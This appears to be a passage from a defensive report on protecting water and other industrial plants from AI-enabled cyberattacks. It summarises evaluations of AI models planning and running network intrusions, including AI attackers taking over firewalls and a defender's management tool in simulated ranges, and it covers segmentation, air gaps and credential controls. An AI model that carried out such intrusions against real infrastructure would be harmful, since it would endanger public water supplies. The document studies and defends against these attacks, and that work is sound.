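In another October study, Frenos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, tested AI models on planning attacks but not on carrying them out. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to achieve a particular objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan.

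Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, less often than the best foreign model that anyone can download, which succeeded in 36.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused to help.

A plan that looks complete can still fail at the first unexpected setting. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models had to deal with a controller that rejected a command and a display that did not change. A planner working from a description would not necessarily foresee either problem. Frenos also supplied information that an intruder would normally have to gather. Booz Allen's models gathered much of theirs from inside the network, so this second gap between the Frenos test and a real attack may be smaller than it looks.

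However, Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that the company guided the models with fairly simple software, and that a better set-up could have improved the models' results. A poor plan can also be dangerous, since even a failed attack may disturb equipment and interrupt service.

Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services to the kinds of organisation their results are likely to alarm, so independent teams should repeat both studies, name the models and publish the number of runs. Booz Allen's basic finding is still easy to believe, because AISI, which sells no such services, had already seen a model finish Cooling Tower in May.

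### How cost and speed are changing

AISI measures the trend in attackers' abilities with a time horizon. It works out how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI said it was unclear whether their results marked a new, faster trend.

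The measurements become unreliable for the longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the full set of tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The direction of the trend is well supported, but the difference between four months and five is too uncertain to base a budget on.

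*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On the challenges Irregular rates as easy, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. On the hard ones, it rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Firewalls and some other controls protect a system only as long as attackers do not know of a flaw in them. Such flaws are getting easier to find, but these results are not evidence that a model can find one in any given product.

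Costs are already low. A full 100-million-token run on AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which on average got halfway through The Last Ones. On Zero Energy, a much harder network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a complete success was $168, or 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's. At that price, one attempt against each of 300 similar networks would cost about $50,000. Many small water utilities are easier targets than Zero Energy, although an attacker would first have to get a model without its safeguards. (Downloadable models, which are easier to strip of safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading ones in AISI's tests of July 2026.)

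An attacker can also save money by building on someone else's progress. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used what a different model had already achieved on the same target. A utility that removes an intruder but leaves some of the intruder's changes in place may therefore leave the next one with less work to do.

Hardening still slows attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours in its median run on Zero Energy, whereas the fast run in Booz Allen's laboratory got into the control zone in 16 minutes. The networks and goals were too different for an exact comparison, but 15 hours would give a night operator and an on-call engineer a realistic chance to react. However, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours on the same network, so the delay fell by almost two-thirds from one model to the next.

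### Which links are now cheap to cross

The test results are most discouraging for the middle of Alder Valley's attack path. There, an attacker who already has an office laptop must explore the network, find the remote access server, get a working password and recognise which machine leads to the controls. Models have now done this kind of work on several networks. Where AISI recorded the cost, it was a few hundred dollars or less. Obscurity also gives little protection, since Booz Allen's models understood an unfamiliar plant without its documents.

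The last digital step, from the control room to the PLC, also takes little effort if the PLC lacks authentication or still has its default password. The utility should assume that a capable model with an operator's powers can use all of them competently.

The tests show much less about how an attacker gets in. AISI's first two ranges started with the attacker already inside, and the router error spoiled the part of Zero Energy that would have tested the outer machines. The tests included no clerks who might open attachments and no vendor's technician to impersonate. None of them covered an attack like the telephone call to Alder Valley's night operator, although a model that can explain the dosing system fluently would presumably make the caller more convincing.

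The tests also do not show how often a model would get past people trying to stop it. Haigh said that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. RAND and AISI have both called for tests with active defenders. Early results from such tests are in the section on monitoring.

The evidence that AI attackers can control physical equipment consists largely of a robotic arm that moved after a person had agreed to it. Causing a dangerous overdose would take more than one successful command, because the attacker would have to keep the chlorine high for long enough to matter while an analyser measured it and operators could walk over to the pump. False readings on the operators' screens could mislead them but would not increase the pump's capacity. None of the tests shows a model sending a command over a connection that did not exist.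 Even on Zero Energy, the unexpected route ran through a working router that people had configured wrongly.

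## Limiting connections between networks

Since the AI models in these tests needed existing connections, a defender can protect a plant by keeping fewer of them and controlling what passes over the rest. Dividing a network into zones and permitting only listed traffic between them is called segmentation. There are several permanent ways to do it, and they differ mainly in what stops the unwanted traffic, which may be a setting that somebody can change or the lack of a cable. (Plans for disconnecting in an emergency are the subject of a later section.)

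### From shared switches to separate networks

The table runs roughly from the weakest arrangement to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What may pass | What enforces it | What an attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual networks and access lists | Whatever the settings allow | Settings on shared switches and routers | An administrator's login, or one wrong setting |
| Firewalled zones | Listed connections between zones | Firewall software | The firewall, or a machine that may already connect |
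| Intermediate zone with a jump host | Sessions relayed by the jump host | Its login, and a firewall on each side | The login, or a flaw in the jump host |
| Encrypted dedicated link | Messages between devices that hold the keys | Cryptography, sometimes with a separate fibre | The encryption device, its keys, or a machine at either end |
| Cross domain solution | Data in an agreed form, in either direction | Several checks, some of them in hardware | The checks, using harmful content in a valid form |
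| Data diode | Any data, in one direction | Hardware with no return path | Nothing can come back through it, so the attacker needs another route |
| Physical separation with no link | Nothing over a network | No shared equipment and no cable | The people and portable devices that cross the gap |

A virtual local area network (VLAN) makes one switch behave like several. The switch labels each message with a number and delivers it only to ports assigned to that number, so Alder Valley could run its office and control room through the same switch without the two exchanging messages. An access list is a router's rules about which addresses may contact each other. Both are cheap, and most existing equipment supports them.

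Dividing a network into firewalled zones limits connections further. IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial security, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and calls the controlled paths between them conduits. Alder Valley could put the dosing PLC in its own zone, with a conduit that admits only Modbus messages from one SCADA server. Some firewalls also inspect the contents of messages. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends allowing only traffic whose structure and values match a description of what is expected. A conduit that did this could block an absurdly high chlorine target, but an attacker who controlled the SCADA server could still set any target within the permitted range.

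A jump host, such as Alder Valley's remote access server, is a computer in the intermediate zone where every outside session ends. NCSC wants all vendors to share one well-defended entrance, which the operator opens only when someone needs it. It also wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that no machine in the control room has to accept connections from outside. The jump host needs prompt updates and strong logins. According to Cybersecurity Dive, remote access software is one of the water sector's biggest weaknesses and has enabled several Iran-linked campaigns against American utilities.

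Alder Valley most needs encrypted links to its pump stations, some of which it reaches over a telephone company's network. ASD's ACSC tells operators to treat any such network as potentially hostile and to encrypt with a dedicated device at each end, never with the encryption built into OT equipment. A utility that owns its cables can also reserve a pair of fibres, or one wavelength of light, for the plant. Encryption stops someone on the line from reading or altering commands, but it doesn't stop a captured SCADA server from sending harmful commands over the encrypted link.

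A data diode typically has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so no change of settings can make it carry data backwards. It doesn't examine the data, so a diode that points into the plant will deliver malicious files as well as good ones. A cross domain solution also examines the data. At a minimum, NCSC expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side reads it, because a flaw in that software could let the sender take control.

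Physical separation means that two networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. It is easy to confuse with isolation. If Alder Valley's control room had its own switches and a single cable to the intermediate zone, it would be physically separate from the office, but an attacker could still get in through the cable. Unplugging the cable would isolate the control room, provided that it could keep working alone. A physically separate network with no such cable at all has an air gap.

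In the attack graph, an outward-facing diode removes the inward edge at that point, and an air gap removes the network edges in both directions. The other arrangements leave the edges in place.

### Why settings are a weak barrier

In July 2026, ASD's ACSC and its international partners described VLANs, access lists and similar administrative controls as "minimally effective" at separating vital systems from the rest. They accept such controls as an interim measure for utilities still working towards physical or cryptographic separation.

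A VLAN separates two networks only through settings stored in the equipment they share. Changing one line of those settings can join the networks, and an engineer inspecting the room would see nothing different. The change can be an honest mistake, as with the router fault in Zero Energy. Operators can reduce the risk by setting up each switch by hand instead of letting switches copy VLAN settings from one another. They can also keep internet-facing systems off any switch that serves the plant.

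The same weakness affects some services that utilities rent. A telephone company may carry a customer's office and plant traffic over one network and separate the two with labels, a method called multiprotocol label switching. The labels direct the traffic but don't encrypt it, so ASD's ACSC requires operators who use this method to add encryption at the edge of the OT network.

Because the boundaries between networks depend on settings, the management network is itself a target. Administrators use its connections and logins to configure switches, routers and firewalls. An attacker who gets into it can open a path to the control room, use it and close it again. The joint guidance therefore recommends separate management ports and cables, which administrators should reach only from dedicated workstations. Software that configures a whole network from one place saves work, but one stolen login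 might then be enough to change every boundary.

AI attackers have already targeted management tools. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack a simulated company network ten times while another AI defended it. In several runs, the attacker took over the firewalls by logging in to their administration pages with default passwords. In eight runs, it also took over Velociraptor, the tool the defender used to manage the company's computers, and used it to send its own commands. Dividing the network into seven segments gave little protection once the attacker controlled the equipment that enforced the divisions.

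### One reading out, one update in

Alder Valley can send out chlorine readings without opening a path back into the plant. The analyser sends each reading to the PLC, which passes it to the SCADA server. The server stores it in a historian, a database of plant readings. NCSC recommends sending a continuous one-way copy to a second historian in the intermediate zone. Office staff query that copy, so they never connect to the plant.

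A data diode suits this job because the plant doesn't need a reply. If a reading is lost, another follows within seconds. Most network software relies on the receiver confirming that each message has arrived, so a diode installation needs software on both sides that can work without confirmations. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations by blocking two-way exchanges.

A software update has to travel the other way. Suppose the SCADA supplier publishes a fix for a serious flaw. An engineer downloads it on the office side, checks that it came from the supplier and tests it on a spare machine. Someone then has to move it into the control room, through the jump host or on a memory stick, before the engineer can install it.

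An outward-facing diode blocks software updates from entering the network. A second diode could carry them inwards, but it couldn't check whether they had been tampered with, and the two diodes together would restore a two-way path. A cross domain solution can check simple data, for example by confirming that a chlorine reading is a number between two limits, but no comparable check can confirm that a large program contains nothing harmful. The utility therefore has to trust the supplier, and an attacker who compromises the supplier could reach the utility through an update.

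Other needs also lead operators to reconnect the networks. Computers in the control room need the correct time, partly so that the timestamps in their logs match, and many plants get it from the office network or the internet. Plants may also depend on the office network for passwords, network addresses, certificates, backups or storage. A single physical server may run both office and plant systems. ASD's ACSC asks operators to build local versions of these services inside the OT network, such as a local clock. This makes the plant independent of the office, but someone has to maintain the extra equipment.

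Vendor support is the hardest of these to make one-way, because a technician repairing the dosing controller has to both see its readings and make changes. Alder Valley could send the readings out through a diode and have the technician phone instructions to an operator. That would remove the remote login, but repairs would take longer and the operator would have to judge whether the caller was genuine. Relying on site visits instead might be acceptable for the dosing equipment but not for all nine pump stations.

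NCSC wants operators to write a business case for each connection before building it. The case should name a senior person who owns the risk and record whether the connection would make the plant dependent on an outside service. For Alder Valley, a sensible result might be a data diode for readings, a jump host that stays off until someone needs it, and a separate network for chemical dosing, where the possible harm is greatest.

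### Four hours against 48

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that network layout slows AI attackers. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 against two professional training ranges with no defender present. The model took 4 hours and 11 minutes to capture the first, which represented a technology company with about 20 machines. It took about 48 hours to capture the second, which had only about 15 machines but split them between a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

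Balassone and colleagues later used both ranges for 20 runs of about five and a half hours each, with an AI defender in every run. The attacker imitated five known hacking groups in turn. It captured machines in all ten runs on the company range. On the two-organisation range, all ten runs ended in a win for the defender or a stalemate, although in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended. Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcome, since neither the hacking group nor the defending model changed it.

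The ratio of 48 hours to 4 overstates the difference. The 4 hours were the better of two sessions, whereas the 48 were the total of several, some of which the team also used to compare ways of organising the attacker. The 48 hours also covered two organisations, each with its own Active Directory. The fastest capture of one of the two took 11 hours and 24 minutes, less than three times the 4 hours for the company.

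The ranges also differed in their passwords. On the company range, every move the attacker made between machines relied on default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and none required a software flaw. The harder range had strong passwords and limited how quickly anyone could guess them. The number of segments can't explain the results, because the company range had seven and the harder range had six.

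The two studies give different explanations for the harder range's resistance. In one of the runs that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe, a weak defender put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker captured nothing. They attribute this to the strong passwords and the limits on guessing. Balassone and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, attribute similar results on the same range to segmentation, but they also report that changing the preset passwords on security tools was the most effective defensive action in their 20 runs.

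Time may also have mattered, since five and a half hours is about half what the attacker had needed to capture one undefended organisation on the harder range. Balassone and colleagues reply that their attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a later breakthrough.

Some details do support segmentation. In one run on the harder range, the attacker found a working login but a firewall stopped it from going further. In another, it mapped about 40 machines through an unprotected remote desktop service but could not break into any of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues separately tested Opus 4.6 on a single network of ten web servers, ten staff computers and ten databases. In an hour, it took the hidden data from the web servers and staff computers but none from the databases, which it could reach only through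 one service on one machine. Limiting the connection therefore helped, at least for an hour, but the attacker never found that service, so the test did not show whether it could be stopped there.

Segmentation probably slowed these attackers, but neither study shows by how much. A better experiment would run the attack twice on the same network, with the same passwords, and change only the boundaries. It should use newer models, since others have overtaken Opus 4.6, and include industrial controllers, which both ranges lacked. Independent researchers should run it, because the companies behind these studies supply the agents and the ranges.

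The long attack on the harder range also shows how a shared password can let an attacker past a network boundary. The model broke through when it cracked an administrator's password that several machines shared, which gave it access to six machines it had been unable to enter. The network allowed those logins, so from then on the attacker looked like an administrator.

### A simulation with assumed numbers

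*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of mismatched networks by simulating both. The model hospital network has 100 devices in five groups. Each possible link between devices in different groups exists with probability 0.006 in the segmented version and 0.025 in the connected version. The simulated attacker compromised about 36 devices on average in the segmented version and 56 in the connected version. A measure of exposure that gives more weight to important and highly privileged devices was 56.3% higher in the connected version.

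The team chose all the probabilities and did not measure them in any hospital, so the 56.3% follows from the assumptions and is not an estimate of how well segmentation works. The formula for how an attack spreads from one group to another makes this clear. Leaving out the terms for other defences, the chance that a compromise crosses a given link is

p = b × (1 + 1.25A) × (1 − 0.85S)

where b depends on the two devices, A is the attacker's AI capability and S is the strength of segmentation, both between 0 and 1. The chance can't exceed 0.95. Below that cap, full segmentation cuts it by 85% whether the attacker is weak or strong. A defender would most like to know whether segmentation loses value as attackers improve, and this model cannot answer that because the formula assumes that it doesn't.

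Adding 35 one-way connections to the segmented network raised exposure by only about 4%, while the two-way version raised it by 50%. This comparison exaggerates the danger of making only the 35 new connections two-way. The two-way network had 396 links, nearly twice the 202 in the one-way network, which is close to the number you would get by making every link two-way, including the original ones.

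The simulation is still useful for comparing designs under stated assumptions, which is all that Patel and colleagues claim for it. It also illustrates how a few extra links between groups can expose many devices not directly connected to them, which is easy to miss on a network diagram.

### How air gaps fail

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. Its main target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Siemens PLCs helped to control the centrifuges. The control network had no connection to the internet, and analysts generally believe that the program got in on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. (Many reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it.)

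Stuxnet exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows to spread from USB drives and across local networks. It looked for computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program PLCs, and from there changed the PLCs' programs so that the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds. It replayed recordings of normal readings to hide the change. Outside analysts estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges. The attackers needed no network connection into the plant because people carried Stuxnet across the gap and the engineers' own software delivered it to the PLCs.

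The air gap still made the attack much harder. Stuxnet's makers could not rely on watching the plant and correcting their mistakes, so they had to learn about the equipment in advance and build that knowledge into the program. Today's AI attackers, like the model that edited the wrong display in Booz Allen's laboratory, depend heavily on feedback, which a model running outside an air-gapped plant would not get.

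An attacker might put a small model on the USB drive so that the program could adapt by itself, but the available evidence suggests that this would not yet work well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested alias2-mini, a model of about 30 billion parameters that customers can run on their own hardware. As an attacker, it captured none of the 164 pieces of hidden data in a set of simulated networks, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. Alias2-mini would also need more computing power than most control-room machines have. However, they tested only one small model of this kind, and a program that finds an unnoticed link to the outside would not need to carry a model.

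Plants have such links more often than their diagrams suggest. A supplier may have left a telephone or mobile modem in a cabinet for its technicians to dial in, and nobody removed it when the contract ended. NCSC warns that supplied products can contain undocumented devices and that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the diagram. A maintenance laptop creates an intermittent link. If a technician uses it on a hotel network on Monday and plugs it into Alder Valley's dosing PLC on Tuesday, malicious software from the hotel network can reach the PLC even though the two networks were never connected.

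An air gap also makes staff rely more on memory sticks to bring in updates and take out records, which can weaken the gap. Many plants check each stick on a separate scanning computer, but ASD's ACSC points out that this computer may miss updates and so fail to recognise newer malicious software. The control systems also fall behind on patches, and outside specialists have less chance of noticing that something is wrong.

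Operators can test whether their networks are still separated. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly trying to reach each network from the other, raising an alarm if an attempt succeeds, and monitoring for new routes between them. NCSC also recommends scanning all the organisation's public internet addresses, including unused ones, and suggests arranging similar checks of connections that suppliers provide. None of these checks would find the technician's laptop or a USB stick that someone carries in. For those, Alder Valley would need rules about what people may bring into the control room, and probably its own laptop that never leaves the plant.

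## Least privilege and the protection of credentials

Some connections into a plant have to stay, because operators and engineers work through them. The utility can still limit who uses each one and what that person can do with it.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and they compared the rule to the military's "need to know". Applying the rule to programs as well as people matters more now that some programs are AI agents.

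Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles support least privilege. Under default denial, a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. If an administrator makes a mistake in a list of permissions, someone gets locked out and complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a user's permissions may have changed since. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box.

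### An access matrix for Alder Valley

An access matrix is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each device. Each cell lists what that user or program may do to that device. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the idea in 1971, and it is still a clear way to see what an attacker could do with a stolen account.

Suppose that Alder Valley's treatment plant has three PLCs, including the one for dosing, and that the nine pump stations have one each, for a total of twelve. Suppose also that the utility originally gave everyone who needed any access the same full powers, because that was easier. Each of the four accounts below could then watch all twelve PLCs, change their targets and replace their programs. The table shows the matrix after the utility has narrowed it.

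| Account | Dosing PLC | Two other plant PLCs | Nine pump-station PLCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch, change targets | Watch, change targets | Watch, change targets |
| Engineer | Watch; replace the program during an approved job | Same | Same |
| Dosing vendor | Watch and change targets in a booked session | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pump-failure prediction tool | Nothing | Nothing | Watch, through a copy of the readings |

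Before the change, a thief with any of the four accounts could command twelve devices. After it, a thief with the engineer's, vendor's or tool's account can command none on an ordinary day. With the vendor's account, the thief can command one device during a booked session, and with the engineer's, one device during a job on a single PLC.

The operator's account can still command all twelve, so the worst case has improved less than the average. Alder Valley can't just delete cells from that row, because one person runs the whole system at night, but it can restrict the account to the control room's consoles and narrow the commands it can send. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with the FBI and three US government departments, suggests separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The operator's account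 could then change the chlorine target but only read the alarm threshold, so a thief using it could raise the chlorine but not the level at which the alarm sounds.

Permissions can also be limited in time, which protects much better against a stolen password than against an infected machine. If an engineer replaces a PLC's program twice a year and gets four hours for each job, the permission exists for eight of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.09%. Someone who tries the engineer's stolen password at a random moment will almost certainly gain no useful access. But malicious software on the engineer's workstation can wait for the next job, and an AI attacker loses very little by waiting.

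Programs need rows in the matrix too. The main SCADA server can send commands to all twelve PLCs no matter who is logged in, much like the gateway with fourteen live sessions in Booz Allen's laboratory. If the software on that server enforces the operator's limits, an attacker who takes over the server can ignore them. A separate small server for dosing would take the PLC that controls the chlorine off the main server, leaving it with the other eleven.

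### The life of a credential

An attacker can steal or misuse a credential at any stage of its lifecycle. The login Alder Valley gives the dosing vendor's technician is a good example because much of that lifecycle takes place outside the utility.

The utility should give each technician an account in his own name. If the whole firm shares one login, the records can't show who did what, and the password has to change whenever someone leaves. CISA accepts in its zero trust guide that shared accounts are sometimes hard to avoid in control rooms, and suggests physical controls and a procedure for departing staff. Manufacturers also issue credentials, in the form of default passwords. Greig reported default passwords in American water systems that had been attacked, and these were available to anyone who could find the manual.

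**Storage.** People save passwords in browsers, spreadsheets and shared folders, where the agent in the earlier example found one. A credential vault is an encrypted store that releases passwords only to authorised users. It can also change them automatically, which makes shared passwords much easier to replace, but a thief who gets into the vault gets everything in it.

When the technician logs in, the server usually checks his credential once and then sends his browser a session token, a long random string that stands in for the login. From then on, the server accepts anyone who presents the token. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about systems that, like this one, remember the result of a check instead of repeating it.

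**Delegation.** A technician at a utility may read his password out to a colleague who is finishing a job for him. An engineer may put her login into a script that runs every night. In both cases the utility no longer knows who or what is using the account, and the script has all of the engineer's permissions, though it may need only one. It is safer to issue the colleague or the script a separate credential with fewer permissions.

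An account with an end date closes even if everybody forgets about it. In a plant, however, expiry can cause an outage. If two devices encrypt their messages and a certificate expires, they may stop communicating. Partly for this reason, CISA generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption in operational technology. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but leaves the message readable, so an expired certificate need not halt the process.

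The utility has to revoke a credential early if the technician changes jobs or loses his laptop. Disabling his account may not close a session that is already open, because the server may now be checking only the token. Staff therefore also need a way to end sessions. A controller or server that is cut off from the network will not receive the revocation until somebody reconnects it or updates it on site.

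### What each control prevents

A hardware-bound key is a small device, or a chip inside a laptop, that holds a secret and never releases it. To log someone in, the server sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the web address the browser is visiting. If a technician has followed a link to a fake page, the signature contains the fake address and the real server rejects it. A typed one-time code doesn't have this protection, since a fake page can pass the code to the real server within seconds.

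Granting access for a single task is often called just-in-time access. The technician asks to work on the dosing controller, someone at Alder Valley approves, and the system lets him reach that controller from two until five on Tuesday. CISA says operators often limit vendors' remote connections this way. It also warns that approval has to be quick, or staff will set up unofficial ways around it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued similarly in 1975 that protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly.

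A dedicated administration workstation has no email or ordinary web browsing, and administrators manage important systems only from there. Malware on a machine can capture the passwords typed into it, so it makes sense to type the passwords for privileged accounts on the machine least exposed to outside material. This precaution is useful, but it did not stop the two Astra models on AISI's Zero Energy network.

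With a separate identity service, the plant has its own directory of accounts and passwords. CISA advises against any direct connection between the office's identity system and the plant's. If the plant uses Active Directory, it should ideally have its own "forest", an installation with its own accounts and administrators. The guide gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has stolen Active Directory credentials from office networks and that US agencies link to the Chinese state. If the office and the plant share a directory, credentials stolen from the office may also work in the plant.

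In a brokered session, an intermediary logs in to the equipment for the technician and supplies the password itself. Help Net Security's *AppGate gives OT supervisors live monitoring and session termination controls* (2026) describes a commercial product that does this. The technician never sees the password, a supervisor can watch the session and end it, and a session cannot start unless recording starts too. This is the company's account of its own product, with no independent test of how well it works. The basic logic is still sound, because keeping the password from the technician prevents an attacker from stealing it from them.

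| Control | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound key | Fake login pages, guessed passwords, reused passwords | Malicious software acting after login; an impostor who persuades staff to register a new key |
| Access for one task and time | Use of a stolen credential outside the agreed window | Misuse during the window |
| Dedicated administration workstation | Theft through an infected attachment or web page | Attacks through flaws in the workstation or the network around it |
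| Separate identity service for OT | Use of a captured office directory to create or take over plant accounts | Use of the same password in both networks |
| Brokered session | Theft and later reuse of the equipment's password | Takeover of the broker, or of the session it has opened |

None of these controls fully protects a session that is already open. Suppose malicious software on the technician's laptop copies his session token and sends it to an attacker. The attacker doesn't need the password or the hardware key, because the technician has already logged in with them. Justin Chin of the identity company Ping Identity said at an industry event in December 2026 that attackers with access tokens can probe applications for weaknesses faster than human defenders can respond, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*. He recommended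 gateways that check every transaction, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. A server can also tie the token to a secret in the laptop's hardware, so that a copy is useless on another machine.

Both measures fail if the attacker stays on the laptop and sends commands through the technician's real session. Every check then finds the right person, the right device and the right time. The utility can still limit the harm by making the session itself narrow, so that it reaches one PLC, allows only certain changes and closes at five. A supervisor might notice something odd and cut it off, but a single harmful command takes less than a second. For the most dangerous commands, a valid session should not be enough by itself. (The next section deals with approving individual commands.)

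Reused or shared passwords helped the AI attacker move between machines on both professional ranges described earlier. A utility with little money should therefore change default passwords and give each machine its own password before it buys a broker or a gateway.

### Zero trust in a working plant

In an office, a zero trust system checks each request and refuses doubtful ones. A plant can't always do that safely, because the refused request might be an operator's attempt to stop a tank from overflowing. CISA and its partners say that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to operational technology is "neither reasonable nor feasible". They keep the central assumption that an attacker may already be inside, but adapt the checks to the equipment.

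Much of the checking takes place above the controllers, at the jump host and at the boundaries between zones. The guide strongly recommends a jump host with multifactor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a hardware key. It also calls for changes to security rules to go through the same formal review as changes to machinery. Engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff each consider what could go wrong, and someone makes a full backup before and after the change. This is slower than changing a firewall rule on an office network, but it reduces the chance that a new restriction stops the pumps.

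The NSA's information sheet of 8 October 2026 is mainly for the US military, its contractors and other national security systems. The agency says the guidance also applies to critical infrastructure outside defence, though MeriTalk reports that it set no deadline in the announcement. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA calls for continuously verifying devices, workflows and communications as well as users, and warns that attackers are using AI to automate reconnaissance and develop attacks faster.

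Checking workflows could help with hijacked sessions. If Alder Valley's gateway had access to the list of open maintenance jobs, it could refuse a new program for the dosing PLC unless an open job required one, even if the request came from the engineer's own workstation with valid credentials. An attacker would then have to wait for a real job or create a false one, so the system that records jobs would need protection too.

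Chin suggested running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first and tightening the rules gradually. This would probably suit Alder Valley, whose staff are unlikely to remember every legitimate connection. But a gateway in this mode blocks nothing, and a small utility may never find the time to tighten the rules. Alder Valley should set a date for enforcement at the start, and someone should check that each connection the gateway has recorded is needed before adding it to the permitted list.

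### Controllers that cannot authenticate anyone

If the dosing PLC can't check who sent a command, Alder Valley could put a small gateway directly in front of it. The SCADA server would send its Modbus messages to the gateway through an encrypted connection that authenticates the server. The gateway would unwrap each message and pass it on. CISA recommends this kind of wrapping where the equipment doesn't support a secure protocol. If the gateway can also parse Modbus, it can allow the server's changes to the chlorine target and reject everything else.

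Many PLCs also have a key switch on the front. In one position the controller accepts a new program, and in the other it runs its existing program and blocks changes. If staff leave the switch in the second position and lock the key away, an engineer has to walk to the cabinet before anyone can reprogram the PLC over the network. This protection depends on someone turning the key back after each job. CISA's guide recommends multifactor authentication for changes to the logic of critical systems, and notes that many plants already use physical access as the second factor.

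These measures leave two ways in. Someone could plug a laptop into the short cable between the gateway and the PLC, where nothing checks identity. An attacker who has taken over the SCADA server could also send messages through the gateway, as they could through a firewall, so the gateway's list of permitted messages has to be short.

Some utilities may already own equipment that supports secure versions of Modbus, DNP3 and other industrial protocols. According to CISA, these versions are often switched off to simplify integration or keep older devices working. Alder Valley should check whether its existing controllers support them and require them in new ones, so that each replacement leaves one fewer device that accepts commands from anyone.

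### Emergency access without a network

Tight permissions are dangerous if they lock out the people who need to act. CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which staff use only when normal access fails. These accounts should be short-lived and strictly audited, with written procedures for their use.

The first precaution is to reduce how often anyone needs such an account. If the plant's identity service runs on a machine in the control room, operators can log in as usual when the office network or the internet is down. Single sign-on, where one remote service handles logins for many systems, may not work in a disconnected plant, so Chin recommended registering contractors locally in advance.

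If the local identity service fails too, Alder Valley needs a simpler way to log in. It could keep a long random password in a sealed envelope in the control room safe. The password would be for an account that works at only one console and can't log in over the network. Using the account would trigger an alarm and write an entry to a log on that console. Afterwards, an engineer would change the password and seal the new one in an envelope.

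An emergency account that worked remotely would be a bypass, like the all-powerful administrator account in the earlier example. Requiring someone to be in the room removes that route. An attacker could also lock everyone out so that an engineer types the emergency password into a machine the attacker already controls. Staff should therefore use the emergency console for nothing else.

Rules for emergencies and for normal operation can also conflict. AppGate's product refuses to start a vendor session without a recording, which is sensible in normal operation but much less so in an emergency when the recorder has also failed. The utility therefore has to decide in advance who can waive the rule. Staff should practise the whole procedure at least once a year, with the network disconnected.

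### Giving an AI tool its own identity

An AI tool that the utility installs needs its own account. If Alder Valley runs its pump-failure tool under an engineer's login, the tool gets all her permissions, nobody can tell from the logs whether she or the tool took an action, and the utility can't revoke the tool's access without revoking hers.

Most such tools only need to read data. The principles for AI in OT that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 include a fictional assessment of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system needs sensor readings, maintenance records and enough computing power, but none of its listed requirements involves sending commands to the generator. According to the principles, language models typically work in the business network, potentially on data exported from the plant. Alder Valley's tool could also work on exported data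 by reading the copy in the intermediate zone, and a data diode in front of that copy would keep the tool from sending anything back to the plant.

Read access still needs limits. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic have lasting value to attackers. A tool that predicts pump failures from vibration needs none of them, and if it runs on a supplier's servers, whatever it reads has already left the operator's network.

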